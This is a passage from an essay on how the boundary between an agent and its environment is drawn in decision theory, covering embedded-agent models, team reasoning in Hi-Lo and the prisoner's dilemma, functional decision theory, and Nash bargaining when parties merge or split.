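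This doesn't help the original neighbours, whose strengths differ. The stronger one has 2 units whether both stay at home or both raid. For the stronger neighbour, staying at home is worth 1 + q and raiding is worth 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q, which is higher unless q = 1. The weaker neighbour still needs a fence, however alike the two think. A theory that derives the disagreement point from a boundary B would therefore also need to state how much choices on the two sides of B depend on each other.

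### An automaton inside the grid

Meulemans and colleagues make the agent part of the universe it predicts, but they don't limit its thinking to what that universe can compute. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from this limit in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that the world is always too big for an agent to learn completely, so an agent should never stop adapting.

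Their environment is a set of cells that all follow the same local rule and can together carry out any computation, as in the Game of Life. They define the boundary b(F) of a finite group of cells F as the other cells that a theorist has to know, along with F, to work out the next state of F. A single cell in the Game of Life has a boundary of 8 cells. To predict it two steps ahead, the theorist also needs to know the 24 cells around it.

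The agent is an automaton inside this world, with cells for input, output and memory. One rule produces the output from the input and the memory, and another updates the memory. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the memory's boundary over some number of steps is exactly the input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting on a partly hidden environment. The dualistic picture is then correct, even though the world is computing the agent.

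The condition resembles Critch's requirement of no infiltration. If a stray pattern could reach the memory without passing through the input cells, the automaton would not meet the condition. But the definition of b(F) doesn't single out agents, because any patch of empty grid has a boundary too. The theorist chooses the memory cells, and the rule of the world then determines their boundary.

The cells are also fixed, so the construction has the grasshopper's problem. A glider, a pattern that travels across the Game of Life, soon leaves any finite group of cells. Orseau and Ring's window can follow the glider, but only if the utility function already identifies it.

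Because its memory is finite, every such automaton has inputs and outputs that it can't produce in combination. Lewandowski and colleagues also define a goal for it called *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, either from nothing or from a record of its past. If an automaton repeats 1,000 random bits that it produced earlier, its interactivity is close to 1,000. Endless zeros score almost nothing because a short program can produce them even without the past, and so do new coin tosses, because the past doesn't help to predict them. An automaton with room for only 100 bits couldn't store the random sequence. Lewandowski and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

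K is generally impossible to compute, so the paper uses prediction error instead. The agent's score is how much smaller its errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero, so the theorem that such an agent is suboptimal follows almost directly from how the score is defined.

The experiments used agents that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and reached higher levels of it with more layers, while interactivity collapsed in networks with a common nonlinear component. These results are useful evidence about learning methods, but they reveal little about boundaries because the agents had no outside world to deal with.

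### What each treatment still needs

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) goes back to a boundary in physical space, a closed surface through which the agent acts by sending out physical quantities. No effect can travel faster than light, which limits how much of the world the agent can influence. The surface stays fixed in the model, so the theorist has to place it in advance.

| Treatment | Status of the boundary | What somebody has to supply |
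|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring | dispensable after the first step | the possible initial programs, and what the utility function measures |
| Meulemans and colleagues | fixed given, without independence across it | the agent's actions and perceptions |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | derived from the rule of the world | the cells that hold the agent's memory |
| *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* | fixed given | the surface |

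The boundary is not a primitive in any of these theories, because none has an axiom about how the best choice may change when the boundary changes. But two of them include results that could help in writing such an axiom, since they state when a theorist may treat an embedded agent as separate from its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues require everything that affects the agent's memory to come through its inputs. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's choices to carry no information about the rest of the world, except about the effects of those choices.

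These conditions don't always hold together. Identical twins have separate brains, just as strangers do, but a twin has more reason than a stranger does to treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

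## Can the theory let the players themselves vary?

Game theorists start from a fixed list of players and nearly always treat each individual as a separate agent. Even twins who expect to choose alike count as two players, each deciding individually what to do. A few philosophers and economists think this is a mistake. They hold that the *unit of agency*, the individual or group whose choice a theory evaluates, can change, so two people may face the same problem either as two agents or as one.

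Hurley (2003), in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, argued that we can judge acts by their consequences without fixing the individual as the unit that acts. Units can overlap, so we also have to ask which one should operate. Her later chapter, *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, defines a unit of activity by what we treat as background when working out the consequences of what the unit does. The background is whatever happens outside the unit, so choosing a unit means drawing a boundary between agent and environment.

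The economist Michael Bacharach called the reasoning of such a unit *team reasoning*. He defined it, in a passage quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, as working out the best feasible combination of actions for all the members of one's team, then doing one's own part. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), he complained that game theory can't straightforwardly explain some of the simplest forms of human coordination. His main example was a game called Hi-Lo.

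### The café or the car park

Suppose Ann and Ben have lost each other again, and each can wait at the café or in the car park. They get the same payoff in every case:

| | Ben at the café | Ben in the car park |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann at the café** | 2 | 0 |
| **Ann in the car park** | 0 | 1 |

They should obviously both go to the café, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the assumption that they are rational. If Ann thinks Ben will go to the café with probability p, going there is worth 2p to her and the car park is worth 1 − p. She should choose the café if p is above 1/3 and the car park if it is below. Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects Ann to do. Each can therefore infer only that the other will go wherever they expect to be met. Meeting in the car park is a Nash equilibrium too, since neither could do better by going to the café alone.

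Making Ann and Ben care about each other doesn't help. If each adds the other's payoff to their own, the 2 becomes 4 and the 1 becomes 2, and they have the same problem with larger numbers.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, trace the difficulty to the question "What should I do?", which has no definite answer here. Ann and Ben can answer "What should *we* do?" by comparing the four combinations of places. The best is for both to go to the café, and each can then do their part. In the language of Cartesian frames, Ann now reasons as a member of the team and no longer treats Ben's choice as part of her environment.

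Gold and Sugden set out this reasoning as a rule of inference. A person should do their part in a combination of actions A if they belong to a group S and the members of S have common knowledge of three things:

- Every member identifies with S, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
- Every member wants to maximise the same payoff function U.
- A is the only combination that maximises U.

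If S has one member, this is ordinary individual reasoning, so the standard theory is a special case in which the unit of agency is always one individual.

### When the other player may not be on the team

Team reasoning leads to a more controversial result in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the payoff to the player on the left:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −2 |
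| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

An individual does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if the team's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, it is 3 when both cooperate, 2 when both defect, and 1 when only one cooperates. Two team reasoners who know they are both team reasoners will therefore cooperate.

The economist Ken Binmore objects to this analysis. He argues that if the payoffs already include everything that governs a player's choice, a rational player must defect, and someone who cooperates must have had different payoffs and so been playing a different game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants *as an individual agent*, and that a player who sees the problem as "ours" acts on the team's payoffs instead.

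Under Binmore's approach, players who share a goal would still need a reason to expect each other to cooperate. Suppose we give each player the team's average as their own payoff. Both then get 3 if they both cooperate, 2 if they both defect and 1 otherwise. Defecting is the best reply to someone who defects, so the players again face a version of Hi-Lo.

Bacharach allowed for some people to see the prisoner's dilemma as a shared problem and others not to. He compared it to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In his model, each player independently reasons as a team member with probability ω, and otherwise defects. A team member doesn't know whether the other player is one too, so the team needs an instruction that does well on average, given that only team members will follow it.

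If the instruction is for both to cooperate, both will do so with probability ω², exactly one will with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither will with probability (1 − ω)². The team's average payoff is

3ω² + 1 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)² = 3ω² − 2ω + 2.

If the instruction is to defect, the average is 2, so cooperating is better only when 3ω² > 2ω, that is, when ω > 2/3. Instructing only one player to cooperate gives 2 − ω, which is always worse than 2.

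The next table shows what happens if all team members cooperate.

| ω | Team average | Payoff to a team member | Payoff to a player outside the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.32 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | – |

At 0.7, the best instruction for the team is to cooperate, but players who follow it expect only 1.5 each, less than the 2 they would get if everyone defected. The average payoff is above 2 only because it includes the gains of players who exploit the cooperators.

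### What determines ω?

For Bacharach, ω describes a psychological mechanism that players don't control. A player needs the concept "we" to come to mind, and some games prompt this more than others. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016) reports that he thought people were more likely to think as a team when some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another available outcome, and less likely to when a player could gain by double-crossing a teammate. Hi-Lo has only the first feature, and the prisoner's dilemma has both. Face-to-face contact or membership of the same social group can also make team thinking more likely.

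This gives psychologists something to study, but it means that ω comes from outside the theory, as the disagreement point does in Nash's 1950 model. Sugden lets people choose whether to endorse team reasoning, though he thinks instrumental rationality can't determine that choice, because we can't work out the best means to an end until we know whose end it is. Hurley thought rationality could guide the choice of unit, because a person can see that a group they belong to would bring about results they prefer to anything they could achieve alone. Karpus and Gold question why personal goals should have priority once we admit that groups can have goals too. If a moral theory supplies the goals instead, team reasoning becomes a theory of moral choice, which many of its defenders don't intend.

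Sugden's *The logic of team reasoning* (2003) also makes team reasoning conditional on assurance. It presents team reasoning as a principle that people can endorse independently, but must act on only if they are assured that others have endorsed it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. The assurance can come from public promises or from experience. For example, someone who lives where strangers usually give each other directions has a reason to expect that they will keep doing so.

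Roth (2014) argues in *Team reasoning and shared intention* that assurance of this kind is a problem for team reasoning. He thinks that for team reasoning to be truly distinct from individual reasoning, a person's belief that others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence. Hi-Lo shows why one might think so. If Ann has good evidence that Ben will go to the café, she can decide to go there by ordinary best-reply reasoning, without thinking of the two of them as a team.

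This objection is strong for Hi-Lo but weaker for the prisoner's dilemma. There, a player reasoning as an individual has no reason to cooperate even with conclusive evidence that the other player will, because defecting would bring 4 instead of 3. Team reasoning therefore still makes a difference when people base their expectations on evidence.

### Whose utility does the team maximise?

*Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold 2014) describes the team, or its utility function, as "an additional primitive" of decision theory. The basic idea of team reasoning places no constraints on this function. For her examples, Gold assumes that the function rises with each member's payoff and treats the members symmetrically. She notes that different theories relate it to individual utilities in different ways.

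The average used above conflicts with Nash's axiom of scale invariance. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by ten, the team's average becomes 16.5 if both cooperate and 19 if only the first cooperates. A team that maximised the average would therefore tell the first player to let the second exploit them, although nobody's preferences have changed.

If the payoffs are amounts of money, the average has a clear meaning. Otherwise the team could maximise the product of the players' gains over a disagreement point, as in Nash's solution. If that point is what they get when both defect, cooperation is the only outcome in which both gain, whatever units we use. But the team then needs a disagreement point to define its goal.

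Theorists also disagree about whose interests count. Bacharach's team members want what is best for both players, even if one turns out not to be on the team. Suppose a player who cooperates alone gets 1 instead of −2. The players then average 2.5 if only one cooperates, compared with 2 if both defect. Bacharach's team member should therefore cooperate even if the other player is almost certain to defect. Sugden's team member wouldn't, because there is no assurance that the other player will cooperate.

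The members could instead count only their own payoffs. With the original numbers, a member who cooperates expects 3ω − 2(1 − ω) = 5ω − 2, so the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 0.8. Gold and Sugden explain why Bacharach couldn't define the team's objective this way. A person joins the team by identifying with a group, so people can't begin by identifying with the team itself.

### Can experiments detect team reasoning?

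Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley had 56 Dutch students play two Hi-Lo games for money. The better equilibrium paid ten times as much as the worse in one game, but the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 of the 56 students chose the better option.

This result fits team reasoning, but it also fits a much simpler explanation. If a student assumes that the other player picks at random, the better option is the best reply in both games. Even when the payoff ratio is 10 to 9, the better option is the best reply as long as the other player picks it with a probability above 9/19, or about 0.47. Gold and Sugden accept that theories of imperfect rationality predict the same choice, but they object that we shouldn't have to assume a failure of rationality to explain why people solve such an easy problem. That is a fair objection to the theory of rational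 choice, but it doesn't show how the students reasoned.

The prisoner's dilemma looks more informative, because someone who expects the other player to choose at random should defect. Gold and Sugden cite a review of experiments in which 40 to 50 per cent of players typically cooperated, even though they played anonymously and only once. Bacharach took such mixed results as support for his model. But people who dislike unequal outcomes, or who like to repay kindness, may also cooperate. Karpus and Gold point out that experimenters who pay in money have to assume players want as much money as possible for themselves. If some players don't, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

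A more distinctive implication of Bacharach's model is that, if players know ω and the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and −2, either nobody cooperates or more than two-thirds do. Team members defect when ω is below two-thirds. A cooperation rate of 45 per cent would therefore count against the model for these payoffs, but it would be consistent with the model if cooperating alone paid 1 instead of −2. An experimenter could vary this one payoff and look for a jump in cooperation, though changing it might also change how many people think as a team.

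### Counting every copy as oneself

An agent can also expand without any sense of "we". Critch read functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, as a way of drawing a boundary. On his reading, an agent that chooses for all its copies draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and considers them all itself.

The boundary of such an agent depends on similarity of reasoning rather than identification with a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperates with an exact copy even if it cares only about its own payoff, whereas a team reasoner needs to adopt the team's objective. The agent has no reason to cooperate with someone who reasons quite differently, however much their interests overlap.

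Similarity also changes Bacharach's calculation, which assumed that each player comes to think as a team member independently of the other. If the players are exact copies in the same situation, either both think this way or neither does. The instruction to cooperate then gives an average payoff of 3ω + 2(1 − ω) = 2 + ω, which is better than 2 for any ω above zero.

Critch objected that, under functional decision theory, someone still has to say when two algorithms are running the same function. He thought this requires boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms, to mark each algorithm's inputs, outputs, inside and outside. In his view, the theory therefore moves the problem of where to draw boundaries from physical space to the space of algorithms without solving it.

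For example, suppose that Ann's program always cooperates, while Ben's cooperates unless the stakes are above 100. The stakes today are 3. If we treat the stakes as fixed, both programs cooperate and we might count them as one function. If we treat the stakes as an input, the programs are different functions. The programs are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in whether they count the stakes as input or background.

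A defender of the theory could reply that an agent needs to know only how strongly others' choices depend on its own, not which algorithms are "itself". This dependence can be a matter of degree. As in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent should cooperate if the probability q that the other player makes the same choice is above a threshold, which is 6/7 (about 0.86) with the payoffs used here. A nearly identical program may therefore be similar enough to justify cooperation.

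This reply removes the need for a sharp line, but the agent still has to find q. For functional decision theory, q has to reflect what Ben's program would do if Ann's gave a different answer, not just how often the two programs have agreed in the past. But Ann's program always gives the same answer, so the agent has to work out what would follow from an answer the program never gives. This is the same problem that arose with the five and ten dollars. Critch's complaint therefore still applies, though it matters less for exact copies, whose code anyone can compare line by line.

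### Bargaining when the parties can merge or split

Hofmeyr and Ross, in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, note that people identify with groups only temporarily. If so, the list of parties may change during the talks. Suppose the second neighbour turns out to be a couple who each have 1 unit of food if talks fail, while the first neighbour still has 2. The harvest of 10 requires everyone's consent.

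If the couple bargain as one party, Nash's solution splits the harvest 5–5. If they bargain as two people, the three-party version of his solution gives each person 2 of the 6 units of surplus. The first neighbour then gets 2 + 2 = 4, and the couple get 1 + 2 = 3 each, or 6 together. The couple gain a unit by bargaining separately, even though nobody's garden or appetite has changed. The first neighbour now has a reason to claim to be two people as well.

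An additional axiom could block this by requiring that the total going to the people involved stay the same when parties merge or split. Dividing the harvest in proportion to what each party has without a deal satisfies this axiom. The first neighbour then gets 5 units whether the others count as one party with 2 units or two parties with 1 each. But this rule needs utility to have a natural zero. If we add 2 to all the first neighbour's utilities, their fallback becomes 4, the total becomes 12, and the rule gives them 8, which corresponds to 6 units of food. The axiom is therefore hard to combine with Nash's requirement that the choice of zero for utility shouldn't affect the outcome.

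The axiom may also be too strong. If the couple only start describing themselves as two parties, the split should stay the same, as it should under any other redescription. But if each of them gains the power to refuse the deal alone, the situation has changed. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast their approach with social choice theory, in which a group and its members rank the same alternatives. In their theory, a group's options can differ from those of its members. Here the couple has one signature to give or withhold as a single agent, and two as separate agents. A bargaining theory would need to account for this difference before determining how many parties there are.

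It would also need a rule for who may change the list. Under Sugden's definition, also quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. The couple could then become two parties by changing their minds whenever that benefited them. Critch's requirement that a boundary not depend purely on the system's own judgement would rule this out, but the parties would then need some outside test, such as who signed the last contract.

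Each change in the list also requires a new disagreement point. If the couple separate during the talks, someone has to decide how much of their garden each keeps, which means drawing a boundary inside what used to be one party. The theory would also need a rule for whether a promise the couple made still binds either of them.

The two neighbours could also merge into a team and ask what "we" should do about the harvest. If their team maximises the average amount of food, every way of sharing the 10 units is equally good. Gold and Sugden's rule then gives no answer, because it requires a single best combination. To choose a split, the team needs an objective that depends on who gets what, such as the product of the neighbours' gains. Measuring those gains requires knowing what each would have had without a deal, so the neighbours still need the disagreement point from before they merged.
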